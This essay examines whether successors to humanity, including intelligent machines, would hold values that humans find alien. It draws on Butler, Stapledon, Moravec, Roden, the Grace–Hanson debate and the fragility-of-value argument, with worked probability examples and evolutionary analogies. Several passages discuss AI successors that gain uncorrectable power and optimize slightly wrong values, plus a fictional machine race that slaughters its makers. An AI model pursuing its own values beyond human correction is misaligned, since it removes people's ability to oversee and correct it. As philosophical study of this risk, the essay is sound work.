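# Do successors come to hold alien values? Value divergence between successive dominant forms of life and intelligence

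## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

About five million years ago, human ancestors had a brain volume of roughly 350 cubic centimetres. Modern humans have about 1,350, and most of the increase came in the last two million years. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* gives these figures in a survey of how socially learned traits change over time, and adds that humans have modified more than a third of the Earth's land area. One lineage of African apes became the main force on the planet's surface, and its members came to want new things along the way. The ancestors presumably cared about food, safety, mates, rank and their young. Their descendants still care about all of these, but some also care about proving theorems, keeping religious fasts, or protecting whales they will never see.

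This replacement raises a general question. When one kind of agent or life form takes over from another as the main force on Earth, will its values be ones that the earlier kind could recognise or welcome? An ape of five million years ago could not have understood theorem-proving, let alone judged whether the world should contain so much of it. Humans are better placed because they can think in advance about what may come after them, whether that is their own distant descendants, deliberately altered humans, intelligent machines or some other animal. But they could recognise a successor's values without welcoming them, just as people usually understand what a conqueror wants even when they oppose it.

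### Values, agents and dominance

An agent is anything that chooses actions in a way that steers toward some outcomes and away from others. Its values are what it aims at, or would choose to bring about if it could. The word is descriptive here, so a value may be admirable, petty or monstrous. Final values are things an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental values are things it wants as means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) observes in *The Future of Human Evolution* that most people assign only instrumental value to corporations and nation states, which matter to them insofar as they serve human needs. His examples of things people enjoy for their own sake include humour, love, games, dancing and friendship.

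Anyone comparing a predecessor with a successor needs to distinguish instrumental values from final ones, because instrumental values overlap easily. Two species with nothing else in common may both want territory and energy. An observer who saw only their fight over territory might conclude that they valued the same things.

A successor is the kind of agent or life form that becomes dominant, and a predecessor is the kind that was dominant before it. An obvious objection is that bacteria were never displaced. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) puts the oldest undisputed fossils at about 3.5 billion years old and the evolution of cells with nuclei from simpler ones some 1.8 billion years later. Bacteria still outnumber all animals and plants. The disappearance of the dinosaurs left most of them in place, and the disappearance of humanity probably would too. *darwin among the machines*,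 an online commentary on a letter of that name by the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, also questions whether humans rule the Earth at all.

If "dominant" meant most numerous, the objection would be correct. If it meant heaviest in total, plants would be dominant, and humans still would not be. The objection is weaker if dominance means influence, or having the largest effect on what happens to the environment that different forms of life share. Bacteria may well have been dominant in this sense too for most of the Earth's history, since ancient photosynthetic bacteria put oxygen into the air, which is a bigger change than any humans have made. But that change was extremely slow. Today, whether a particular forest stands or a species of whale survives depends more on what humans want than on what any other organism does. Humans can therefore be called dominant in the sense of influence, but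 this kind of dominance always refers to a particular period. The values of the dominant kind deserve special attention because they shape the world in which everyone else has to live.

### Descent, construction and displacement

A successor can arise in several ways. In succession by descent, it is the predecessor's offspring, as modern humans are the offspring of small-brained apes. In succession by displacement, a rival from another lineage takes a vacant or contested place. Mammals did this after the large dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, mainly because of an asteroid. The average size of mammal brains relative to their bodies has risen since. In succession by construction, the predecessor builds its successor. Intelligent machines that took over running the world from their builders would be an example, though no artefact has yet taken the leading role on Earth.

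The routes differ in what can pass from one side to the other. Parents hand on genes and, in some species, teaching. Builders can try to put their own aims into what they build, and may fail. A displacing rival need not take anything from the loser. These differences alone don't determine how far apart the values will end up. At 25 years to a generation, five million years of descent is about 200,000 generations, over which small differences between parent and child could add up. An artefact made last year by skilled people might resemble its makers more closely than such distant descendants resemble their ancestors.

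### Selection, in genes and in culture

Much of the argument about successors depends on selection, change that occurs because the bearers of some traits survive, reproduce or are copied more than others. *The Units of Selection*, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives the standard statement of when selection happens, in three conditions. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation). Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in a given environment (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Where all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population will change.

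Nothing in this list mentions genes, and Vallinder argues that culture satisfies it as well. One of his examples is the length of hunters' arrows, which varies within a community. Hunters whose arrows bring in more game are more likely to survive and to be copied, so those lengths spread. A hunter who averages the arrow lengths of the three best shots he knows still inherits something from them, even if he copies nobody's arrow exactly. Vallinder's other example is closer to values. Communities with generous norms of food-sharing may hold together better, lose fewer members, and so leave more people who share food generously.

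The extension to culture is contested, at least in its stronger forms. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) lists values among cultural traits, but warns that a change in their distribution over time does not by itself show that culture evolves, because that depends on the mechanisms of change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* adds that analogies with biology do not come close to settling the philosophical questions, and some philosophers hold that culture meets the three conditions only occasionally. The list of conditions is also open to revision. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's version perhaps the most commonly cited and then offers two new formulations.

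The question about successors needs only a modest claim, though. People differ in what they value, they learn some of their values from others, and some values spread more than others because of how they lead people to act. This is hard to deny, and if it is right, values can change under selection without anyone deciding that the new ones are better. They may also change quickly. Nautilus reports that Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue that culture has overtaken genetics as the leading force in human evolution, because cultural practices now spread faster than genes can.

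### Butler, Stapledon and Moravec

Four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler, then living in New Zealand, applied it to steam engines. His letter "Darwin Among the Machines" appeared in *The Press* on 13 June 1863, according to a later newspaper article about it, Papers Past's *Darwin Among the Machines*. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on the letter's history, recounts how Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and asked where this would end. His answer, later reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, was that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would be to machines what intellect had been to humans.

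Butler expected the machines that succeeded humans to feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition and to want for nothing. Humans would look up to them as the summit of what the best and wisest person could aim at. Humans would be to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off than before. He expected the machines to be kind because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and assist at the birth of new ones. That reason would hold only as long as the machines needed people, and Butler conceded that they might eventually reproduce without help. He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine.

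The letter is at least half a joke, and its conclusion fits oddly with what comes before, but it shows that someone can admire a successor and still object to the succession. Butler objects to servitude but not to the machines' values, which are better than human ones by human standards.

Two years later, in the 1865 essay "Lucubratio Ebria", Butler took the opposite view. He wrote that machines were extra limbs, and that it was a mistake to treat them as separate beings that would triumph over mankind. An umbrella was an organ for keeping off rain, a pocket-book held part of a man's memory, and a railway train was a giant foot that five hundred people could own at once. On this view, humans keep changing as they add to themselves, so machinery is part of human descent and not, as in his 1863 account, a constructed successor to worry about.

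The British novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon (1930) made differences in values central to the story of *Last and First Men*. The novel covers about two billion years, and its narrator belongs to the eighteenth human species (Heller 2022, *Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon*). Stapledon called it an essay in myth rather than a prophecy. In the preface he warned that many of our most cherished ideals "would seem puerile to more developed minds", and said that one aim of such fiction was to prepare people to entertain new values.

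The most useful episode for this question is the rise of the Great Brains, the fourth human species. The Third Men, who love living things, create the Great Brains, who care only for knowledge. The Great Brains feel no more for men and women than for material in a test tube, and each values even itself as little more than an instrument of knowledge. When their research stalls, they order the slaughter of all useless animals. After a rebellion they kill the Third Men too, except for a docile strain and some specimens caged for experiments.

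Through those experiments the Great Brains come to see that their victims valued love, art and one another with the same clear-sighted conviction that they themselves had about knowledge. They conclude that their own insight into values is defective because they have too little body and lower brain tissue, which they cannot remedy. So they spend many thousands of years designing the Fifth Men, who will be able to feel everything the Great Brains cannot. They still want perfect knowledge, and they reason that only a better-balanced kind of mind could reach it.

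Stapledon's novel describes a coherent case that simpler accounts leave out, in which an agent understands another's values, accepts that they are as well founded as its own, and still cannot come to hold them. It also shows a predecessor deliberately making a successor with different final values because doing so serves the predecessor's own. As fiction, the novel is not evidence about what successors will do.

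By the 1980s the idea had moved from fiction into robotics. *Mind Children*, published in 1988 by Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology, and our DNA will have lost an evolutionary race to a new kind of competitor. In a 1995 headline, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, *Wired* summed up his view that robots would "Displace Us as the Dominant Form of Life on Earth".

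In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) explained why he found this prospect natural. He argued that humans have two forms of heredity, one biological and carried on DNA, the other cultural and passed from mind to mind by example, language and books. The cultural part already contains far more information, and intelligent robots would let it exist on its own. Humans would keep the Earth as a kind of nature preserve while machines spread into space. Moravec called the machines the children of our minds, learning our skills and "sharing our goals". Yet he also predicted that robots would slowly develop "purposes of their own" as they made more decisions unaided. The two statements are in tension, since goals that machines share with people at the start may not stay shared.

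Moravec also described a way for individuals to join in. A robot surgeon replaces a living brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation. Later writers call the result an upload, meaning a software emulation of a particular person's brain. The uploaded person runs ten thousand times faster, finds old friends slow, and turns down the sense of boredom to work comfortably on long problems. More changes follow, and soon the friends complain that the person has become more like the machines. The person has changed through a series of convenient adjustments, choosing each one, without a rival ever taking over. Moravec left readers to decide whether humanity would then have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new.

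### The Panglossian view

Moravec was cheerful about all this, and a general argument might justify his cheerfulness. Evolution began with unconscious life and produced minds, language and reason. Culture and technology then brought longer lives, more knowledge and higher productivity. Perhaps, then, people can trust the same processes to keep producing good things, whatever creatures carry them forward. Bostrom calls this the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best, and he makes two objections to it.

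One is that survivors will see a record of success however unlikely that success was. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life arises, it dies out before anything evolves that can wonder about its origins. Every creature that does wonder will still find itself on one of the other 0.1%, with a long history of success behind it. Life might nearly always reach intelligence (the optimistic hypothesis), or do so one time in a thousand (the pessimistic one). If someone picked a planet at random and found intelligent life there, the find would be about a thousand times more probable on the optimistic hypothesis, and so would be strong evidence for it. But humans did not pick their planet at random. On either hypothesis, any observer is certain to find a history of success, so that history is not evidence for one over the other. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect.

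Some philosophers would dispute the even ratio because they hold that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. By that rule, the optimistic hypothesis regains its advantage. The objection also has limited reach, because the filter applies only to what observers need in order to exist. It undercuts any inference from the long evolution of life from single cells, but it does much less to weaken inferences from the gains in health and knowledge of the past few centuries, since people would have existed to ask the question without those gains.

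Bostrom's other objection applies to both stretches of history. Even if past improvement was close to inevitable, nothing guarantees that it will continue. He sets aside sudden catastrophes and futures in which life becomes simpler, and asks whether complexity and intelligence could keep increasing while everything people value disappears. He sketches two scenarios in which this happens, both driven by competition among minds, but predicts neither. He claims that we have no strong reason to assume that the traits we care about will be an advantage in the future, or that they won't, so we should be closer to agnostic than trusting. Lewontin's conditions fit this view well, because they require some traits to spread more than others but don't require the traits that spread to be good.

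The word "progress" raises a further problem. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom prefers "technological development" for the growth of capability, because "progress" implies that things are getting better, and growing capability need not mean that. The same caution applies to values, perhaps with more force. Creatures that prize reason and language will see the events that produced reason and language as an ascent. Creatures that came after us and prized something else could also see their history as an ascent, with humanity as one of the lower steps; Stapledon's narrator takes this tone toward the First Men. So the approval of whoever is currently dominant is little evidence that values have improved. The Panglossian view needs the approval of the predecessors, and we have no record of what they would have thought for nearly all of life's history. Written accounts of what people cared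 about go back only a few thousand years.

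## When do a successor's values count as alien?

A successor's values could be "alien" in at least three senses. The successor may want different things than we do. We may be unable to understand what it wants, or why. Or we may understand its values fully and find that the world it makes is worth almost nothing to us.

Each reading has its own test. The content test checks for overlap between what the predecessor and the successor each want for its own sake. The understanding test checks whether the predecessor could grasp what the successor is after, given plenty of time and good explanations. In the rating test, the predecessor uses its own values to rate the world that the successor brings about.

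Only the rating test bears directly on whether the predecessor has lost something it cares about. Values are therefore "alien" in the strict sense if they fail that test badly, meaning that the predecessor would find their fulfilment nearly worthless even after understanding them. Values that fail only the content test are "different", and values that fail the understanding test are "opaque". Whether values are alien also depends on the predecessor, since a world that one predecessor would find worthless might suit another very well.

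The tests can easily give conflicting answers. A woman with no interest in music can leave her house to a family of violinists and be glad that they will enjoy it, although their values differ from hers. A father may be unable to follow a page of his daughter's work in topology and still think it a fine way to spend a life, so he rates her values highly even though they are partly opaque to him. Conversely, a child can understand the "paperclipper", the stock example of an alien successor, which wants as many paper clips as possible, but nobody would want to leave it the Earth. Two agents can even have values with the same content and still not want each other as successors. *An even deeper atheism*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, mentions two full-scale egoists, Bob, who wants good things for Bob, and Sally, who wants the same things for Sally. Their values fit the same description, but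 neither would want the other in charge.

### Darwin's hive-bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin thought that a social animal whose intellect became as active as a human's would develop a moral sense, but not the same one as ours. He compared it to the sense of beauty, which various animals have to some degree although they admire very different objects. As an extreme case, he imagined people reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women, like worker bees, would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and no one would think of interfering.

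Darwin's bee-people fail the content test about as badly as anyone could. They pass the understanding test, because Darwin needed only a sentence to convey what they would feel, and anyone who knows how a hive works can see what the killings are for. Their result on the rating test is less clear. Darwin gave them human intellects, so they might also have astronomy, jokes and devoted friendships between sisters. A human observer could be appalled by the killings and still much prefer this world to a lifeless one. By that judgement, the bee-people's values are different and in one respect terrible, but not alien in the strict sense. Someone who thought no other good could make up for the killings would disagree.

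According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin's theory for making the brutal behaviour of bees moral. One can agree with Cobbe that it would be wrong for people to kill as bees do and still accept Darwin's prediction that people raised like bees would feel it to be right. The prediction is only a thought experiment. Bees became what they are over a very long history of selection, and upbringing alone would probably not make human children like them.

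How alien the bee-women's duty seems also depends heavily on how it is described. A duty to kill one's brothers is the opposite of a human one, but the same duty can be described as doing what the family needs, however dreadful the consequences, and many humans have accepted a duty of that kind.

### Roden's disconnection thesis

Darwin could state what his bee-people wanted in ordinary moral vocabulary. David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, considers successors whose values we might not be able to state that way. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) defends speculative posthumanism, the claim that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. His "descendants" include genetically altered children, uploads, artificial intelligences and synthetic organisms, so the claim covers succession by both descent and construction.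 He avoids the word "enhancement" to leave open whether the change would be for the better.

Roden distinguishes humans from posthumans by their relation to a network, not by a human essence that posthumans lack. This planet-wide network, which he calls the Wide Human, consists of people together with their languages, cities, domestic animals and tools. Anything that depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes something to it counts as a wide human, including a toothbrush. Posthumans appear when something that came out of the network disconnects from it. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) explains that to disconnect is to become independent as an agent. A robot remains a wide human for as long as its existence depends on the functions it performs in relation to humans.

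Disconnection in this sense does not determine whether a successor's values are alien. A colony of uploads could leave the network and still care about friendship and football, while a trading program could always depend on human customers and pursue nothing that any human wants for its own sake. But disconnection does remove a constraint, since a successor that no longer needs the human network no longer has to fit into it.

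Roden gives two examples of how far values might then diverge. In one, minds share a "non-symbolic workspace", a medium for rich thinking without language. If its users gave up language, they might lose the capacity for beliefs and desires whose content a sentence can express. The content test seems hard to apply to them, because there might be no list of aims to compare with ours. The other example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective of drones that has great cognitive and technical powers but suppresses its members' individual capacities for reflection and choice. According to a discussion of his book on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, building such a society could negate many features that people value in present ones.

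Roden draws a dilemma from this. People whose technology might produce posthumans ought to assess the prospect, but if posthumans were as unlike humans as humans are unlike other primates, a fair assessment of their lives might be beyond us. He warns against assuming, for instance, that a world with posthumans but no humans would be worse than the reverse. He responds that we can learn what posthumans would be like only from actual cases. Since we have an interest in knowing, he concludes, we have an interest in making or becoming posthumans, which he grants is somewhat paradoxical.

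Becoming a posthuman in order to judge posthuman values is paradoxical, and it is worse if the change can't be undone. The person would also be judging with a posthuman's values, and a successor's approval of itself is weak evidence. Someone who stays human avoids this problem but may never understand what there is to judge.

Roden's argument does establish that being opaque and being alien are different things. If we cannot understand a successor, the rating test gives no result, which is different from a bad result. If we could understand its life, we might admire it or find it empty. Roden also concludes only that such beings are possible, and does not estimate how probable they are.

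### A stable core, or values all the way down?

Successors may want new things only on the surface, while something underneath stays the same. The AI researcher Katja Grace and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a recorded conversation. The game designer Frank Lantz summarizes their argument in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, warning that he is paraphrasing.

In Lantz's version, Grace suggests that instrumental values change a great deal while a set of core values, such as experiencing happiness, has changed much less. She enjoys broccoli. She would not mind coming to enjoy some other food instead, but she would mind losing the enjoyment of food. She thinks that humans may be held in place by being a particular kind of biological creature, whereas an AI could have any values at all. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that the main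 lesson of anthropology is how plastic humans are. He sees no limit to how far human values could change over time, even without AI. He takes the same line in his own words in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a post he wrote after a series of such conversations: he expects human values to change greatly without being much limited by an unmodifiable "human core". (How far they have in fact moved is a matter for the historical record.)

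Hanson then describes a ladder of increasingly general values, starting with someone who likes a particular song. She may not mind if the song disappears as long as people still like hip hop, or if hip hop disappears as long as people still like music. Perhaps even music could go if people had something else complex, difficult and enjoyable that gave scope for skill and expression. Hanson is troubled that he can find no principle for where to stop.

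Grace and Hanson agree about more than they seem to, because each can be right at a different level of abstraction. Human values are highly changeable at the level of particular songs, but at the level of "something like music" they may have been stable for as long as there have been humans. At the most abstract level, stability is guaranteed but uninformative, because every agent that has ever lived has pursued whatever it valued. So neither the claim that values have a stable core nor the claim that they have changed beyond recognition has definite content until someone specifies how abstractly to describe them.

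Grace's reply, as Lantz gives it, is that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. This suggests choosing a rung by going up the ladder until the losses stop being acceptable. If a woman would shrug at the end of hip hop but grieve at the end of music, then music is roughly what she values. This method applies the rating test one step at a time. Different people can stop at different rungs. Some will stop at the bottom, because they love a particular song, town or child and don't regard another as a replacement.

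Hanson has a good answer to this, though. Our choices reveal our values fairly clearly for options close to the ones we face, but hardly at all for distant ones. He finds he has no strong feelings about remote rungs of the ladder. A commenter on Grace's post about the conversation, *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, agrees that humans don't know their own values in a way that carries over to sufficiently unfamiliar situations. If so, the rating test will sometimes give a vague result even when the predecessor understands the successor completely. But this is only a problem in hard cases, and some cases are easy. Another commenter lists a child's laughter, dance, stories, spring sunshine and a good meal as parts of a human core. A world with nothing remotely like these would be a loss on almost any rung where a person might stop.

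Grace also worries in the conversation about a world in which all that happens is that a number in a ledger gets bigger. Hanson replies that humans already want profit, and that people are often unsure which of their goals are fundamental and which are means. He asks whether she would be horrified to learn that her own behaviour was roughly what one would expect of somebody seeking status. Grace answers that it matters whether anyone is having an experience that they enjoy. One agent might act to get the experiences it rates most highly. Another might behave the same way because it calculates a number from its own behaviour and acts to raise it, with nobody there to enjoy anything. Observers who inferred values from behaviour would find values with the same content in both agents, but Grace would rate the two worlds very differently.

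### Is value fragile?

On the ladder, a successor's values can drift a long way in content without becoming alien. An argument associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited from human morality shape it reliably and in detail. Carlsmith says the broader lesson readers take from this is that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to lead to worthless outcomes. The argument, known as the fragility of value, can be set out in five steps.

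1. What the predecessor values has several parts, and the loss of certain single parts would ruin the whole.
2. The successor's values differ from the predecessor's, at least slightly.
3. The successor, or whatever wins out among successors, has the power to push the world very hard towards what it values, and nobody can correct it.
4. When an agent pushes that hard, goals that agreed in ordinary cases separate.
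5. A world chosen without regard to the predecessor's values is worth almost nothing to the predecessor.

If all five hold, even a small difference in content leads to a complete failure of the rating test. The successor need not be hostile or hard to understand.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of the first step is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition might work out the single best experience and replay it for the rest of time. A mind that did not care about contact with reality might put everyone in experience machines, devices that produce the feeling of discovery or friendship without any real discovery or friendship. A mind that did not care about consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything. Each of these minds keeps most human values, but Yudkowsky would find the result empty.

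Carlsmith notes that a decent number of humans, including some of his friends, endorse endless repetition of the best thing, or bliss inside an experience machine, so the first step may be true of some predecessors and false of others. Yudkowsky also seems to require less similarity in places. *In Praise of Boredom* ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness among the values that would be worst to lose, but adds that if an alien species had independently evolved just these few, we might even want to be friends with it. That leaves room for enormous differences in its other values. He does insist that human boredom is subtle, since people tire of some repeated activities but not of others, such as breathing, so an alien with a cruder version might still tire of the wrong things.

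The fourth step is general and does not depend on anyone's feelings about boredom. Carlsmith connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Within a limited range of options, slightly wrong values may correlate fairly closely with the right ones. An agent that optimizes strongly searches a much larger range, where this correlation may break down. If it breaks down entirely, knowing that a world is the best by the wrong values provides no information about how good it is by the right ones. One should then expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is the fifth step.

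Carlsmith uses a comparison from the essayist Scott Alexander to show how this might look among human moral views. Several train lines in the San Francisco area run together through the middle of the system, where a passenger can take any of them, but then split towards opposite ends of the map. Similarly, most moral systems condemn stealing from the poor and approve of giving to charity. Alexander suggests that following one of them to its limit would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while following another would mean putting us in giant jewelled cubes to sing songs of praise for ever.

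### What the numbers do

Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight and its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. A small calculation shows how much the argument depends on the answer.

Suppose every possible world gets two scores, one by the predecessor's values and one by the successor's. Each set of scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If the scores are jointly normal, meaning that they follow the bell curve both separately and in combination, a world's expected score for the predecessor is 0.9 times its score for the successor. A world that scores 4 for the successor, which only about one world in 32,000 exceeds, will on average score 3.6 for the predecessor, a small loss. The proportion stays the same however hard the successor optimizes. If the successor picks its favourite out of a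 million worlds, that world will score about 4.9 by the successor's values and about 4.4 by the predecessor's. The predecessor would have got about 4.9 if it had chosen for itself.

The results are different if only the shape of the disagreement changes, so that extreme errors are far more common than the bell curve allows. In this version, the successor's score, before rescaling, is the predecessor's score plus an independent error drawn from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to keep the correlation at 0.9. A world 4 standard deviations above the mean for the successor then averages only about 1.6 above it for the predecessor. At 10 standard deviations, the predecessor's average falls to about 0.4. The successor's favourite out of a million worlds averages about 0.1, barely better than a world picked at random, because it came top almost entirely through a huge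 error in its favour.

The correlation is the same in both cases, so close agreement between two kinds of agent about ordinary options does not show whether either would like the other's ideal world. That depends on how they disagree at the extremes, which neither Yudkowsky nor Carlsmith has measured.

How much a predecessor loses from a slight difference in values can depend on whether the goods its successor values have diminishing returns. Suppose a successor has 100 units of resources to divide between music, which the predecessor loves, and a certain geometric pattern, to which the predecessor is indifferent. The successor likes the pattern 10% more than music. If each additional unit of either good is worth as much to it as the first, it will spend all 100 units on the pattern and make no music. But if the value of each good grows with the square root of the amount, a successor with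 the same 10% preference will spend about 45 units on music and 55 on the pattern. If the predecessor's love of music follows the same square-root rule, it then gets about two thirds of the value it would get if all 100 units went to music.

In the calculation, 0 is the score of an average world, so its meaning depends on which worlds are averaged. The average world is presumably dust, worth nothing to anyone, if the average covers all possible arrangements of matter. But it could be quite good if the average covers only the worlds that a successor with human or animal ancestry might plausibly build, and then the fifth step would fail even if the fourth held.

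### Grace's objection to the examples

Carlsmith reports a different objection from Grace, which is that the slightly wrong values in Yudkowsky's examples are each missing one whole component. She replies that one could just as well call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But machines that learn to imitate faces don't seem to make that kind of mistake. On a website that generates artificial faces, almost none is oddly shaped, let alone missing a nose, and the errors are small and spread over the whole face.

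A successor that copies its values imperfectly might therefore have values like those faces, a little off everywhere but still recognisable. This seems to be a fair criticism of the examples, which show that some small changes would be ruinous but not how often a change would be ruinous. That probably depends on how the successor gets its values, since teaching a child, breeding an animal and writing a specification by hand go wrong in different ways.

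Yudkowsky could reply that the system generating the faces imitates typical faces rather than searching for the most face-like image possible. When researchers search without other constraints for the image that most strongly activates an image-recognition network, they often get unrecognizable noise. Grace's point is about how wrong the copied values would be, while the fourth step is about what happens when someone pursues them to the limit. A successor that inherited slightly wrong values might remain quite congenial if it pursued them moderately, as people mostly do with theirs, but might be alien if it pursued them as far as possible.

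### Are people alien to one another?

Carlsmith adds that the argument applies to any two humans, not just to machines or other successors, because it assumes only two agents whose values differ slightly. He considers classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. The two groups share a biology, habits of thought and even blogs. Yet if each pursued its values to the limit, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Classical utilitarians might also disagree about which exact state is the best pleasure, and each faction would then see the others as paperclippers. Carlsmith extends the reasoning to a single person at a single moment, who cannot trust even the person she will be after reading a good book.

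Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion. Carlsmith thinks that a great many humans, given unlimited power, would make a world far better than one full of paper clips. Anyone who agrees must reject one of the argument's steps or explain why it doesn't apply to humans. One possible explanation is that humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this hypothesis convenient and so far undefended. Another is that shared bodies, genes and upbringing keep human values similar enough. That may be true, but Carlsmith points out that no one has shown how similar they need to be. Without that threshold, the argument cannot justify counting every human as safe and every other successor as unsafe.

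People with different values have lived alongside each other without finding one another's worlds worthless, but this history is of limited help here because nobody has ever held the sort of power that the third step describes. Laws, rivals and checks and balances have prevented it. Carlsmith suggests that much of the trouble comes from unchecked power, and not only from the values of whoever holds it. A commenter on his essay supports this with the example of population growth. Each new human is another agent who does not quite share our values, yet few of us think that we would be better off on an Earth with a tenth as many people. Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from plurality, because a world of competing agents who want staples, thumbtacks and paper clips might contain nothing that a human would want, even though it had no dictator.

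## What happened to interests and drives in past transitions of life?

For most of the Earth's history, no organism could have found a successor's world worthless, because none had a mind to judge it with. A bacterium steers towards sugar but has no opinion about what the world should contain, so the rating test gives no result for a predecessor like that.

Biologists say that even mindless organisms have interests, meaning whatever selection shaped them to promote. An organism can have interests in this sense without feeling any satisfaction when it succeeds. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of a moth with deceptive markings on its wings. The moth doesn't know what the markings do, and its genes have no intentions. Moths have the markings because, over many generations, genes for convincing markings left more copies than genes for unconvincing ones.

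Animals with brains also have drives, such as hunger, fear and lust, which steer their behaviour. A drive usually exists because it once served an interest, but it can outlast its usefulness, as the human craving for sugar does where food is plentiful.

At the most abstract level, all organisms share an interest in leaving copies of their genes. This shared interest is as uninformative as the most general values on Hanson's ladder. The transitions differ in whose genes an organism's activity helps to copy, and how.

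### From free cells to bodies

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified the events that changed how evolution works. Genes that had copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes. Microbes merged into complex cells with a nucleus. Single cells gave rise to bodies, and some animals formed colonies with sterile workers. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) puts the number of these transitions at seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

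Some of these transitions changed only how life stores and transmits information. Others also created a larger unit that selection acts on as a whole. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey draws this distinction in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). When a larger unit appears, the interests of its parts can conflict with those of the whole.

The complex cell began when an archaeon (a microbe from a different branch of life than bacteria) and a bacterium came to live together. Biologists call a merger of unrelated partners an "egalitarian" transition, but this one ended unequally. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes the archaeon as giving rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium as becoming the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Free-living bacteria usually have thousands of genes. Human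 mitochondria keep just thirteen that code for proteins, according to The Scientist's *Mitochondrial DNA Sneaks into Nuclear Genome*; the others were lost or moved to the nucleus.

The mitochondrion can now leave descendants only if the cell does, so their interests mostly coincide, but they still sometimes conflict more than a billion years after the merger. In flowering plants, mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen. In thyme and many other species, some mitochondrial genes stop a plant from making working pollen, which can leave it with more resources for seeds. Nuclear genes lose by this because they are passed on through pollen too, and nuclear genes that restore working pollen have often spread in response.

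Bodies arose by a different route, from cells that were relatives. Any group of cells that share work is vulnerable to cheats, which skip the work and divide more. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of cheats and cooperators. In a mixed group, cheats leave 20% more descendants than cooperators, but an all-cooperator group leaves twice as many as an all-cheat group. If every new group starts from a large random sample of cells, all groups have the same mix, and cheats make up about 86% of the population after ten generations. If every new group starts from a single cell instead, cheats have no cooperators in their group to exploit, and only about one cell in a thousand is a cheat after ten generations.

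Nearly all animals start from a single cell, the fertilised egg. But new mutations arise as the body grows, and a trillion-celled body offers a great many chances for a cheat to appear. In mammals, a small group of cells becomes the germ line early in development, and only these cells can give rise to eggs or sperm. A mutation that makes a liver cell divide faster may spread through the liver, but it dies with the animal. Meanwhile, selection among bodies favours those that restrain such cells, for instance by making damaged cells destroy themselves. (Plants don't set a germ line aside so early, so they rely more on the single-cell start and on cell walls that keep rogue cells in place.)

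Cancer occurs when the restraints fail. The cells of a tumour vary, pass on their mutations and multiply at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's three conditions inside one body. Selection among them favours fast growth and evasion of the immune system, even though this will kill the body they depend on. The lineage normally dies with that body, but Rainey describes a few that escaped. A venereal tumour of dogs, a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils and several cancers of shellfish spread from animal to animal and have become independent lineages. The dog tumour is thousands of years old, descends from the cells of a single dog and now lives as a parasite on other dogs.

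Under the right conditions, behaviour that harms a group can become its means of reproduction. Rainey cites experiments with microbes in which mutant cells that exploited a simple group also helped to start new groups, much as germ cells do.

Cells kept many of their activities when they went from living freely to forming bodies. A liver cell still takes in sugar, repairs its DNA and keeps its salts in balance, much as its free-living ancestors did, but these activities now promote the copying of genes through other cells. Bodies also have drives, such as fear and affection for the young, that have no counterpart in cells.

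### Genetic takeover

Selection can also change the hereditary material itself. In *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* (1982), the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things to evolve were clay crystals. A growing crystal repeats irregularities in its layers, and fragments that break off carry the pattern with them. Some patterns would have helped crystals grow and spread, perhaps by helping useful organic molecules form. Eventually one of these molecules, something like RNA, would have become better than clay at carrying hereditary information and taken over that role, making the clay dispensable.

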